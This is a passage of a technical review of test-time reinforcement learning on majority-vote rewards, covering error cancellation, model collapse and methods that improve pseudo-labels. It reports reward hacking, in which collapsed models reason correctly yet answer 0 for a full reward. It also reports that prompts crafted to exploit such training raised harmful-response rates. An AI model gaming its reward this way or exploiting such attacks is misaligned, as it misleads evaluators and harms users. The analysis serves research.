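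The majority-vote run also corrected wrong answers to questions outside its training set. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a right one after 20 steps. Three of the other 68 went from right to wrong. To check whether chance could explain the corrections, Wilson and colleagues split the trained model's samples into halves and compared the two majority answers to each problem. About 7% of the answers that were wrong in one half were right in the other, well below the 20% corrected during training. Since the training problems hardly overlapped with these 134, the improvement must have come through the shared weights.

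Gold rewards still produced better majority votes on MATH-500. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not noticeably narrow the gap at step 10, although the comparison was imprecise, so misdirection within each step is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

Small errors may also accumulate over time. The average cosine similarity between majority-vote errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.400 for gold gradients and 0.001 for random rewards. The summed error grew slightly faster than a sum of unrelated errors would. The gap between the majority-vote reward and true accuracy also rose from 9 to 15 percentage points in the vote-trained run, while it stayed at 9 to 10 in the gold-trained run.

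Two runs per reward on one Qwen model are limited evidence, especially since some Qwen models improve even with random rewards. Results from other training runs vary widely. Wilson and colleagues estimate from Shafayat and colleagues' graphs that self-training achieved all of the gain from gold rewards on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 55% of it for Qwen3-14B-Base. They compared gradients only in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, a range that excludes the larger model.

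### Thirty-two questions with wrong majorities

He et al. tested an extreme case by choosing training questions that Qwen3-1.7B-Base got wrong. They sampled 64 responses to each question in a large collection and kept 32 questions on which more than 40% of responses gave the same wrong answer. They then trained the model on these questions with majority votes over eight rollouts.

At a few early steps, the vote was right on one or two of the 32 questions. After step 100, it was wrong on all of them, and the rollouts increasingly agreed on the wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose slightly. The plotted scores went from about 4% to 6% on AIME 2024, a gain of less than one question, and from about 33% to 37.5% on AMC.

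He et al. explain the result as local overfitting, meaning that training on a few questions makes the model more confident about those questions without changing its general behaviour much. That would explain why the wrong labels did little harm elsewhere, but not why other scores improved. Either a shared direction or better formatting would explain the improvement. Training on the same 32 questions with random rewards, or with rewards for readable answers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

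A smaller experiment trained the model separately on each of six questions, using a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong responses. The model's greedy answers to two other questions changed from wrong to right. Each batch held a single question, so errors on different questions could not have cancelled out, and the benefit must have come from something the questions had in common. But the two test questions were the two it had improved on in the earlier one-question experiment. The model may already have been close to answering them correctly, so the result is weak evidence of how often such transfer happens.

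### Small test sets and repeated errors

The 32-question experiment is also evidence for lock-in. The model improved on other benchmarks, but its wrong answers to the training questions became permanent. That could be worthwhile for someone who wants a better general model. In test-time training, however, the model has to answer the same questions it trains on.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect true answers to have the greatest advantage when mistakes recur across many questions, as with a common misconception, or when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate. For example, a model that always uses the same wrong conversion factor would make related mistakes on many physics questions. They tested only mathematics, so their results don't show how often this happens in other subjects.

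The effect of repeating questions follows from the same formula. With the earlier illustrative values and incoherent errors, one batch of 30 questions gives a cosine of 0.88. Ten batches of 30 different questions give a combined cosine of about 0.97 if the gradients stay roughly constant. Ten passes over the same 30 questions repeat the same errors, so the combined cosine remains 0.88. Each question's gradient also repeats on every pass, so training can reinforce a wrong label many times.

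Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes over AIME 2024, under conditions very different from those in which Wilson and colleagues found that errors cancel. Taking new votes on each pass gives some protection if the majority answer changes, but once the majority settles on a wrong answer, every pass repeats the same mistake. No one appears to have replicated the gradient measurements, or to have made them over repeated passes through a small test set. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* gives some reason for concern. On mathematics questions, the Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the wrong answers.

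## What happens when training continues

When Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps, majority votes worked almost as well as gold rewards on single responses. In runs of several hundred steps, however, accuracy often rises, levels off and then falls, while the majority-vote reward keeps rising. In the worst cases, the model gives the same final answer to every question.

### Why one answer for every question earns the full reward

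A majority vote compares a model's rollouts with one another. If a share f of the rollouts for a question gives the majority answer, the average reward on that question is f. This average reaches its maximum of 1 whenever all the rollouts agree.

Suppose three questions have the true answers 12, 7 and 204, and a model gives the same answer to a question in every rollout:

| Answers to the three questions | Average reward from the vote | Average gold reward |
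|---|---|---|
| 12, 7, 204 | 1 | 1 |
| 15, 7, 110 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

When rewards are based on a majority vote, a model that always answers 0 gets the same reward as one that always answers correctly. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expect long training to end with the model giving the same answer to every problem whenever that is easier to learn than solving the problems.

Ordinary updates could cause collapse gradually. On hard questions with scattered answers, a common answer such as 0 can win with only a few votes. Updates on many such questions would all make 0 more likely, so the errors would add up and 0 would win on more questions. This is a conjecture, but it fits the finding that collapse comes sooner on harder problem sets.

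Labels from a single vote by the original model don't have this weakness. They differ from question to question, so a model that always answered 0 would earn a reward only where the label was 0. This may be why fixed labels made training steadier for Shafayat and colleagues. Fixed labels offer less protection if the program also keeps reusing the same responses, as in the experiment where 1,024 small updates reduced accuracy to zero.

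### Collapse on a large problem collection

Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems. Average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC at first climbed about as fast as it did with training on true answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about twice its starting value, which was about 75% of what training on true answers eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers continued to improve slowly.

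With 16 questions per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, around the middle of the first pass. Repeated questions therefore can't explain why the decline began.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model both jumped. The divergence here measures how differently the two models predict each token. After the collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the question. On the easier MATH collection, which has 12,000 training problems, the model collapsed only after more than two passes through the data, or about 1,500 steps.

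### Correct working followed by the answer 0

A model can also collapse while its reasoning stays coherent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with majority votes. The model's scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

By step 846, the model was answering 0 regardless of the question. One problem asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration using 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then put 0 in the answer box. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction proportional to its speed. The model derived the right formula, τ₀/k, and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed, so the responses earned the full reward.

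These two published examples come from one run, so they don't show how often the reasoning was still correct. But they show that a model can score near zero and still be able to solve the problems. The vote rewards only the final answer, and the model can change that answer without changing the reasoning before it.

### Settings that delay the decline

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting and the four confidence rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the number of updates per batch, the number of rollouts and the penalty on drift. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable runs collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through about 17,000 problems.

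Majority voting gave these results within a single pass of about 270 steps:

| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 and 0.8 made label accuracy unstable; 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak; 1.0 gave the best balance |
| Updates per batch of 64 questions | One update was the most stable; 64 small updates led to collapse within 20 steps |
| Rollouts per question | 32 led to collapse within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 4 or 8 remained stable for the whole pass |
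| Penalty on drift | Delayed collapse by about 40 steps but made training more erratic |

More rollouts made collapse happen earlier, even though they make the vote a better estimate of the model's most likely answer. He et al. suggest that the larger sample also pushes the model more strongly towards that answer. If so, using more rollouts to make the vote more reliable can make long training less stable.

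Self-certainty was the most stable confidence reward in these tests, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that it caused collapse in every setting. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, collapsed after about 200 steps on mathematics. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to which reward will last longest on another.

He and colleagues think the rise and fall may be a fundamental limit rather than an engineering problem. Their experiments make a simple fix unlikely, but they tuned the settings on one small model and changed one setting at a time. A combination of changes might delay collapse further.

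### Small and large training sets

The number of training questions made a much clearer difference. He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step:

| Questions in the set | Approximate passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2 | Collapse |
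| 16,384 | 1 | Collapse |

They repeated the runs on the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. The model never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512.

According to Shafayat and colleagues, training on a small set of questions stays stable because the training signal disappears once the rollouts agree. With a large set, the model keeps encountering questions on which its rollouts disagree. It can then increase its reward by learning a habit that produces agreement on any question, such as ending every response with the same answer.

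He et al. attribute the stability to local overfitting instead, because training on fewer questions changed the model less. After 600 steps, the divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. They measured this divergence on the training questions, so it doesn't directly show how much the model changed elsewhere. The result also fits the other explanation, because a model stops drifting when its updates stop.

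Real test-time training gave the same contrast. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 for 600 steps, using all 40 at each step. Its accuracy on those questions rose and then held steady, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. When they trained on the whole of DAPO with the same batch size, accuracy again rose and then fell.

For this model, reward and length of training, the set size at which training collapses is between 128 and 512 questions. MATH-500 is nearly as large as the smallest set that caused collapse. Zuo and colleagues made only 10 passes over it, compared with about 38 in the run with 512 questions, so their stable results on MATH-500 may be partly due to stopping early.

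Difficulty matters as well as size. When Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, it did not collapse in three passes. Those passes took about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as the model needed to reach its peak on the full collection. Its accuracy became comparable to that from training with gold rewards on all of DAPO. They tried selecting the easy problems by the model's true success rate and by the share of votes for the majority answer. Both methods worked, and the second needs no labels.

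### A stable model can keep wrong answers

He et al. call test-time training on small sets a safe application, but their evidence covers only collapse of the whole model. In the run with 32 questions, the majority-vote reward approached 1, while the gold reward stayed below 0.3 on their graph. Nearly all the rollouts for each question agreed, and at least 70% of all responses were wrong, so the model had settled on wrong answers to most of its training questions without collapsing.

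When a whole model collapses, it loses accuracy on questions it never trained on, often because it gives the same answer to all of them. A user could notice this without an answer key by counting how many different questions get the same answer. It is harder to notice when the model settles on a wrong answer to one question, because the rollouts also agree when the answer is right. This error affects only that question, and the model may even improve on others, as in the experiment with 32 wrong majorities. Using a small training set therefore does more to prevent collapse than to keep the model from settling on wrong answers to the training questions.

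### Using collapse to compare models

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own votes. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. This happens when almost all the rollouts agree on wrong answers. They propose the step as a measure of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

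They measured it for seven base models and compared it with how much each model improved on AIME 2024 after one pass of training on DAPO's true answers. They also tested a simpler predictor, pass@256 minus pass@1, where pass@256 is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts.

| Model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from true answers (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
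|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 | 6.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 | 30.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 | 20.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 | 60.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 | 36.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 | 56.67 |

Ranking the models by Model Collapse Step gives the same order as ranking them by gain, apart from one tie. The rank correlation is 0.99, compared with about 0.85 for the simpler predictor. But this result comes from only seven models, five of them from the Qwen family, and one exam of thirty questions. Four of the seven gains are worth at most slightly more than one question.

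A separate comparison in the same paper reverses the order of two models in the table. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable, while Qwen2.5-1.5B reached complete agreement by step 180. The measure may therefore vary between runs or settings, although He and colleagues report that the overall ranking changed little when they varied the number of rollouts and updates.

With settings chosen to speed up collapse, they estimate that testing all seven models takes 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them all on true answers. They say the measure requires no true answers, which is correct for the training, but finding the step as they define it requires labels to measure reward accuracy. A version without labels would need a substitute, such as the step at which the majority-vote reward approaches 1.

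### Which models learn from weak rewards

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* also links long-lasting training to larger gains. It compared Qwen and Llama models trained on very few examples, on wrong labels, or on self-generated rewards. With majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had lasting gains, on both mathematics and science.

The paper defines saturation as the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. Trained on only eight mathematics problems with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated after 302 steps, by which point it had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Models that saturated later did not always gain more, since Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 32.1 points in 170 steps.

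The Llama model's responses were more varied than the Qwen models', so trying too few different solutions does not seem to explain its fast saturation. The models differed more in faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning supports the final answer, which another language model judged. On mathematics, the Llama model often reached a correct answer through reasoning that did not justify it, which suggests that it had memorised the answer.

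To test whether better reasoning beforehand would help, the researchers prepared different versions of the Llama-3.2-3B base model. They trained some further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They also trained some on about 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or only the final solutions. Majority-vote training then substantially improved only the versions trained on full reasoning, and the one also trained on the mathematical text improved most.

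He et al. found a similar effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning. Its reward accuracy stayed above 80%, while a comparable base model's fell almost to zero by step 200. A fine-tuned Llama model still collapsed, but later. Fine-tuning first can make label-free training work better, but the fine-tuning itself relies on labels, since the Llama experiment used only reasoning that led to verified correct answers.

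### Stopping before the peak has passed

If accuracy rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with their true answers. They tested the model on these problems during training and chose the step with the highest accuracy. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same step, so the model was close to its best on those sets too.

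This is a small number of labels compared with 17,398, but the method is no longer fully label-free. The labelled questions also need to resemble the ones that matter. The peaks coincided across several sets of competition mathematics questions, but that doesn't show that a mathematics set could indicate when to stop training on medical or legal questions.

The jumps in reward and divergence are visible without labels. In the DAPO run they coincided with the fall in accuracy, so they would work better as a signal to go back to an earlier saved model than as an advance warning. A gradual decline in accuracy is harder to detect because the reward also rises during useful training.

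Lin and colleagues found that individual wrong answers often become fixed before average accuracy starts to fall, so early stopping is less suited to preventing this.

### Forgetting

A model can also lose abilities unrelated to the test questions. He et al. cite Shenfeld et al.'s finding that forgetting tends to increase with a fine-tuned model's divergence from the original. The smaller divergence after training on 32 questions would therefore suggest less forgetting.

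The direct evidence is limited to mathematics. The models trained on small sets kept or improved their scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but He and colleagues did not test unrelated skills such as translation or following detailed instructions. Updates on a small amount of text can damage another ability. In Saka's experiment, storing 30 facts through next-token training sharply lowered a model's score on school mathematics. Resetting the weights after each task would keep such losses from carrying over to the next one.

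### Changes in how a model handles harmful requests

Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests, and test-time updates can change that behaviour too. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used three collections of harmful requests and measured the share of requests that received a harmful response, as judged by another language model.

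Training on AMC questions alone changed the share of harmful responses by 6 percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. In the remaining one, the share fell from 35% to 5%.

Khattar and colleagues then mixed harmful requests into the AMC questions, six for every ten questions, and tested the models on other requests from the same collection. The share of harmful responses fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, by up to 74 percentage points. It stayed at 1% in one and rose from 82% to 94% in the other.

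They interpret this as amplification, in which voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Not all the cases that began with mostly harmful responses fit this interpretation. The share of harmful responses rose to 94% in one case, but fell from 74% to zero in another and hardly changed in a third, from 90% to 88%.

Their description of how the program counted votes explains this better. If a response contained no number, the program took its last token as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways, so a refusal can win the vote even when most responses are harmful. On this account, voting strengthens the behaviour whose responses end most alike, even if another behaviour is more common.

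The added requests also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. Final AMC accuracy was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after ordinary TTRL in all 15 combinations. The Qwen models still ended above their starting accuracy, but the Llama models ended below theirs in eight of nine cases. The mixed runs were longer to make up for the added requests, but still included about 12% less training on AMC questions. That difference is too small to explain why accuracy fell below its starting value.

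Some of the models began to reuse stock phrases across different mathematics problems, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model often answered 0. This resembles collapse on a large collection, although the mixed set had only about 130 prompts. A small set may therefore protect less against collapse when it contains different kinds of request.

Harmless requests had the opposite effect on safety. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions to the AMC questions, harmful responses became more common in all five models:

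| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | AMC accuracy compared with ordinary TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27% | 38% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22% | 25% | −4.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 9% | 22% | −4.8 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4% | 20% | −14.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1% | 3% | −1.5 points |

Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models learned to follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. This is possible, but a vote on the last token does not reward a model for following instructions well. Training on the same prompts with random rewards would help show whether the votes caused the change. The smallest differences are also uncertain, since the paper gives the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy after ordinary TTRL as 14% in one table and 11% in another.

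Prompts designed to exploit TTRL had larger effects. On one collection, they raised the 8-billion-parameter model's share of harmful responses from about 1% to 45%, while its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. In a test on the smallest Qwen model, a filter that gave rewards only when the majority answer was a number prevented the side effects of ordinary harmful requests. The filter did not stop the attacks designed to exploit TTRL on either Qwen model.

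## Making the vote more reliable

Several methods are designed to improve the vote without checks from outside the model. Some add a second signal, such as the model's confidence or its answers to a reworded question. Others leave the vote unchanged but train less on questions where it seems unreliable.

A second signal helps most when it fails on different questions from the vote. Suppose the vote is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and the second signal on 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about six questions. If the same misconceptions cause both sets of errors, they could both be wrong on all 20. A method that settles close votes well may still fail to correct a wrong answer that nearly every response shares.

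### Weighting votes by confidence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, introduced SCOPE, which gives more weight to responses that the model produced with more confidence. (They are a different team from the one that separated model bias from sampling error.) The confidence at each token is

C = −(1/k) Σ log P(j)

where the sum runs over the k most likely tokens at that position. C is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other tokens in the sum are then very unlikely. This is similar to self-certainty, but it uses only the top k tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

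SCOPE splits each response into steps at the blank lines, averages C within each step, and then averages over the steps. A long, easy passage therefore can't hide a short, uncertain one. If C_i is the resulting confidence of response i, then

pseudo-label = the answer a with the largest value of Σ C_i × 1[a_i = a]

In an example with eight responses, three give the same wrong answer and two give the right one. The right answer wins if its two responses have more than 1.5 times the average confidence of the three wrong ones. If 60 responses gave the same wrong answer and four gave the right one, the four would need more than 15 times the average confidence of the 60.

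SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and labels each subgroup by taking a weighted vote over a random sample of all the responses. When the vote is close, different subgroups can get different labels, so both leading answers earn some reward. When one answer dominates, nearly every sample produces the same label. SCOPE chooses the subgroup size by balancing agreement within the subgroups against the variety of their labels.

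SCOPE's average score over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500 was higher than plain TTRL's on all four models that Wang and colleagues tested. The margin was between 1.8 and 4.4 points. The Llama model lost 1.3 points on MATH-500. Removing one part at a time gave these scores on AIME 2024:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain TTRL | 16.5% | 47.1% |
| Confidence weights only | 16.7% | 47.9% |
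| Subgroups only | 20.4% | 47.7% |
| Both | 22.5% | 52.7% |

Confidence weights alone hardly changed the score, although they seem to have improved the labels. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, label accuracy was 25.4% with plain TTRL, 29.6% with SCOPE using a single group of 64, and 30.7% with the full method. More accurate labels therefore don't guarantee a better model, at least on thirty questions.

SCOPE's main weakness is that a systematic error can give a wrong answer both the most votes and high confidence, and the weights then increase its lead. SCOPE is better suited to close votes in which the wrong responses have low confidence.

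### Comparing the reasoning behind the answers

*CoRE* also considers how similar the responses are. It links every pair of responses that give the same final answer, with strength

A_ij = κ + (1 − κ) × S_ij

Responses with different answers have no link. S_ij measures how much the texts of responses i and j overlap in short strings of characters, and κ is 0.1. The program then multiplies each link by √(w_i × w_j), where the weight w_i grows with the average log-probability of the tokens in response i.

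The name stands for Consensus Rewards via Equilibrium, and the program finds the equilibrium as follows:

1. It gives each of the 64 responses an equal share of the total weight.
2. It calculates each response's support, the sum of its links multiplied by the shares of the responses at the other end.
3. It multiplies each share by that response's support and divides by the average support.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the shares stop changing, and takes the answer with the largest total share as the pseudo-label.

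Because the responses start with equal shares, the most frequent answer has a head start. Suppose n responses are right and a larger number m share a wrong answer. If the average link strength is c among the right responses and c_w among the wrong ones, the right answer wins when

c / c_w > (m − 1) / (n − 1) × e^(−δ/τ)

Here δ is the right group's lead in average log-probability per token, and τ is 0.25. If the right responses are less confident, δ is negative and the threshold rises. *CoRE* uses a lead of about 0.31 as its main example, which multiplies the threshold by 0.29. The formula then gives these thresholds:

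| Right and wrong responses | Equal confidence | Right group leads by 0.31 | Wrong group leads by 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 12 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| 8 and 24 | 3.3 | 0.95 | 11 |
| 4 and 60 | 20 | 5.7 | 68 |

Text similarity alone can't meet most of these thresholds. The similarity score is S = (1 + cosine) / 2, and the cosine can't be negative here because it compares word-fragment frequencies. S is therefore at least 0.5, every link before confidence weighting lies between 0.55 and 1, and c / c_w can't exceed about 1.8. Text similarity can help 8 right responses outvote 12 wrong ones, but 4 right responses could outvote 60 wrong ones only with a large difference in confidence.

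The method also varies the reward for responses with the winning answer, giving each up to 1 depending on how strongly it is linked to the rest of the group. It reduces the update for questions whose responses have little in common.

*CoRE* compares the method with plain TTRL on seven models and six test sets, with three runs of each. CoRE improved on the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, and plain TTRL by 20.4. The advantage comes mostly from separate training on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, where CoRE led by an average of 3.2 and 2.3 points. On the whole of MATH-500, it scored below plain TTRL on six of the seven models. Its largest lead, 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, is misleading because voting weighted by confidence alone scored 7.5 points higher than CoRE.

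The reported variation between runs is doubtful. The standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B are identical for all four training methods on both of the hard MATH sets, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

In a closer look at 128 questions, CoRE changed ten labels from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In most of the ten corrections, empty or endlessly repetitive responses had won the ordinary vote. In one case, "no valid answer" had five votes and the right answer had two. Excluding unreadable responses from the vote, as Wilson and colleagues do, would also have kept "no valid answer" from winning.

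In one geometry problem, fourteen responses reached a fluent but wrong answer by using only one of the two angles needed, and eight used both. CoRE chose the correct answer, while ordinary voting, confidence weighting and the links without confidence all chose the wrong one. The example is encouraging, but a single case can't show how often CoRE corrects a real misconception.

### Rewording the question

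A model may misread one version of a question and understand another. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, used this idea to create labels. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites every question without changing its meaning. The model in training answers both versions eight times, and the program swaps the two majority answers. If â is the majority answer to the original question and â′ the majority answer to the rewritten one, the rewards are

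original question: r_i = 1 if a_i = â′, and 0 otherwise

rewritten question: r′_i = 1 if a′_i = â, and 0 otherwise

Swapping labels between the original question and its rewritten version stops a mistake caused by one wording from reinforcing itself on that wording, but it doesn't reduce the number of wrong labels. If the vote is wrong on the original and right on the rewritten version, the original gets the right label and the rewritten version gets the wrong one. If the model makes the same mistake on both versions, both labels are wrong and swapping them changes nothing.

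Swapping still gives the full reward to a model that answers 0 to everything. A second version of Co-rewarding is meant to prevent this kind of collapse. It takes its votes from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes slowly:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99 the teacher is roughly an average of the model over the last 100 steps, and at 0.9999 it barely changes. Like fixed labels, the teacher's labels still differ between questions when the current model starts to collapse, but they can improve during training.

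Zhang and colleagues trained on separate problem collections and not on the test questions. These are the MATH-500 scores for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Source of the reward | Trained on 7,500 MATH problems | Trained on 14,100 DAPO problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 79.8% | 78.6% |
| Swapped labels | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Slow teacher | 80.8% | 80.6% |
| Both | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 86.6% |

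Swapping accounts for only part of the gain on MATH, because ordinary voting on the original and rewritten questions together scored 80.2%. On DAPO, swapping did not prevent collapse, but the slow teacher kept training stable. Label accuracy rose steadily with the slow teacher, but with an ordinary vote it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

These results don't show that swapping works well on small test sets. In SCOPE's experiments, swapping averaged 39.9% with Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 41.9% for plain TTRL, and 52.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 58.2%. SCOPE was promoting a competing method, but its comparison is the more relevant test for adapting a model to an exam.

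In TTVS, which Bai and colleagues designed for test questions, the model writes the new versions of each question itself. The program trains the model on each version using the vote for that version. It also pools the responses to all the versions for a joint vote, which can correct a mistake on the original if the right answer is more common on the new versions.

The TTVS program creates new versions of a question only if between 12.5% and 87.5% of the responses give the majority answer, so it creates none when more than 87.5% share a wrong answer. If a wrong answer wins with a share within that range, the model receives it as the pseudo-label along with the question, and could change the problem to fit it when writing a new version. The program then checks only the new version's length.

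On Qwen3-4B, TTVS scored 90.3% on MATH-500 and 71.1% on AMC, compared with 85.0% and 61.4% for plain TTRL. Increasing plain TTRL's responses from 32 to 64 raised its scores only to 86.9% and 65.5%. The 64-response run is closer to TTVS in memory use than in total computation, because TTVS samples a full set of responses for every version of a question.

The gain also depends heavily on the filter. Lowering the 12.5% limit to zero reduced the MATH-500 score to 86.4%, and raising it to 25% reduced the score to 86.2%. Bai and colleagues compared these settings by test-set accuracy, which a user without labels couldn't do. The improvements were smaller on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, where Qwen3-4B scored 56.6% before training, 58.1% with plain TTRL and 59.1% with TTVS.

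### Asking the model to judge its answers

Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a separate paper with the same main title as SCOPE's, propose a method in which the model reviews its own answers. SR-TTRL (Self-Reflective Test-Time Reinforcement Learning) adds four steps after sampling:

1. It groups the responses by final answer.
2. It selects one response to represent each answer.
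3. It shortens each of these responses to its main reasoning steps.
4. It has the model compare the candidates, and uses the answer of the most plausible one as the pseudo-label.

Each distinct answer gets one representative, whether 60 responses gave it or only one. Unlike a weighted vote, this procedure could in principle choose the right answer however few responses gave it. It relies on the model being better at recognising a sound solution than at producing one.

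That is plausible for arithmetic slips, which a second look can reveal, but less so for misconceptions, because a model that has learned a false rule will tend to accept a solution that uses it. The model may also reject a correct answer if the response chosen to represent it has poor reasoning, even though another response reached the same answer with good reasoning.

SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.1% to 55.8%, 9.1 points higher than plain TTRL. Wu and colleagues also report that its pseudo-labels were more accurate than those from majority voting. The most useful measurement would be how often the model picks the right answer when a wrong one has a large majority, since overall label accuracy could improve even if the method only corrected close votes.

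### Training less on doubtful questions

The remaining methods try to limit the damage from a wrong label. Wang and colleagues, who separated model bias from sampling error, designed PC-Dr.DPO to make cautious updates when the vote is split. It trains on pairs of responses in which only one agrees with the vote.

For each pair, let ν be the probability that the current model ranks the agreeing response higher, measured relative to the model that produced the responses. The method gives pair i the weight

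weight_i = ν_i^(1/β) / Σ ν_k^(1/β)

where the sum runs over all the pairs for that question. A more divided vote gets a smaller β, which shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks as the vote does. Those pairs need less correction. Suppose one pair has ν = 0.6 and another has ν = 0.3. Each pair's push on the model is its weight times (1 − ν). With β = 1 the weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and the pushes add up to 0.50. With β = 0.25 the weights are 0.94 and 0.06, and the total falls to 0.42.

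The method gives no protection at the first gradient step on a new batch, because the reference is the model from the end of the previous step. The current model and the reference are then identical, so ν is 0.5 for every pair and all the weights are equal, whatever the value of β. The method can make a difference only if the program takes several gradient steps on the same batch.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 model-benchmark combinations. It offers no protection when the vote is decisive but wrong, because it treats a decisive vote as reliable and applies its least cautious updates.

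Lin and colleagues base TTRL-Guard on the flip rate, the share of recent steps at which a question's majority answer changed. TTRL-Guard makes three changes to TTRL.

The first reduces the weight of a question whose majority keeps changing. The main factor is

weight = 1 − λ × flip rate

The program reduces the weight further if a large majority occurs with a high flip rate, or if one answer has dominated from the start. It has to apply the weight to the whole update for the question, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying every reward in the group by the same number would have no effect.

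The formula fits poorly with the evidence behind it. In the Llama model's MATH-500 run, right answers became rare after the flip rate had fallen, but the formula's main factor slows learning before the flip rate falls and restores full weight afterwards. The abstract describes the opposite rule, in which weights fall as the flip rate declines.

The second change gives a small reward to other answers that have at least a quarter of the votes when the flip rate is high. This helps keep a right answer in play when a wrong one has slightly more votes. It can't help when the answers are widely scattered, as they were at the start of Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 run.

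The third change skips some updates on questions where the majority answer used to change but one answer now dominates. Skipping prevents further training towards a wrong answer, but doesn't restore the right one. It also affects questions that have settled on the right answer, because the method can't distinguish the two cases. To limit the loss of useful training, the method skips at random and never drops more than a quarter of the questions at any step.

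TTRL-Guard reduced the share of degraded questions on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 60.2% to 28.0%. Lin and colleagues report a lower starting figure, 53.8%, for the same model on MATH-500, so the 60.2% may come from another run or a broader definition. The earlier conflict between this model's degraded questions and its overall accuracy is another reason for caution. Still, the reduction is large and consistent with the method's aim of slowing harmful updates.

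### Comparing results between papers

Lin and colleagues also ran SCOPE, which allows a comparison under the same conditions. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500:

| Model | Plain TTRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
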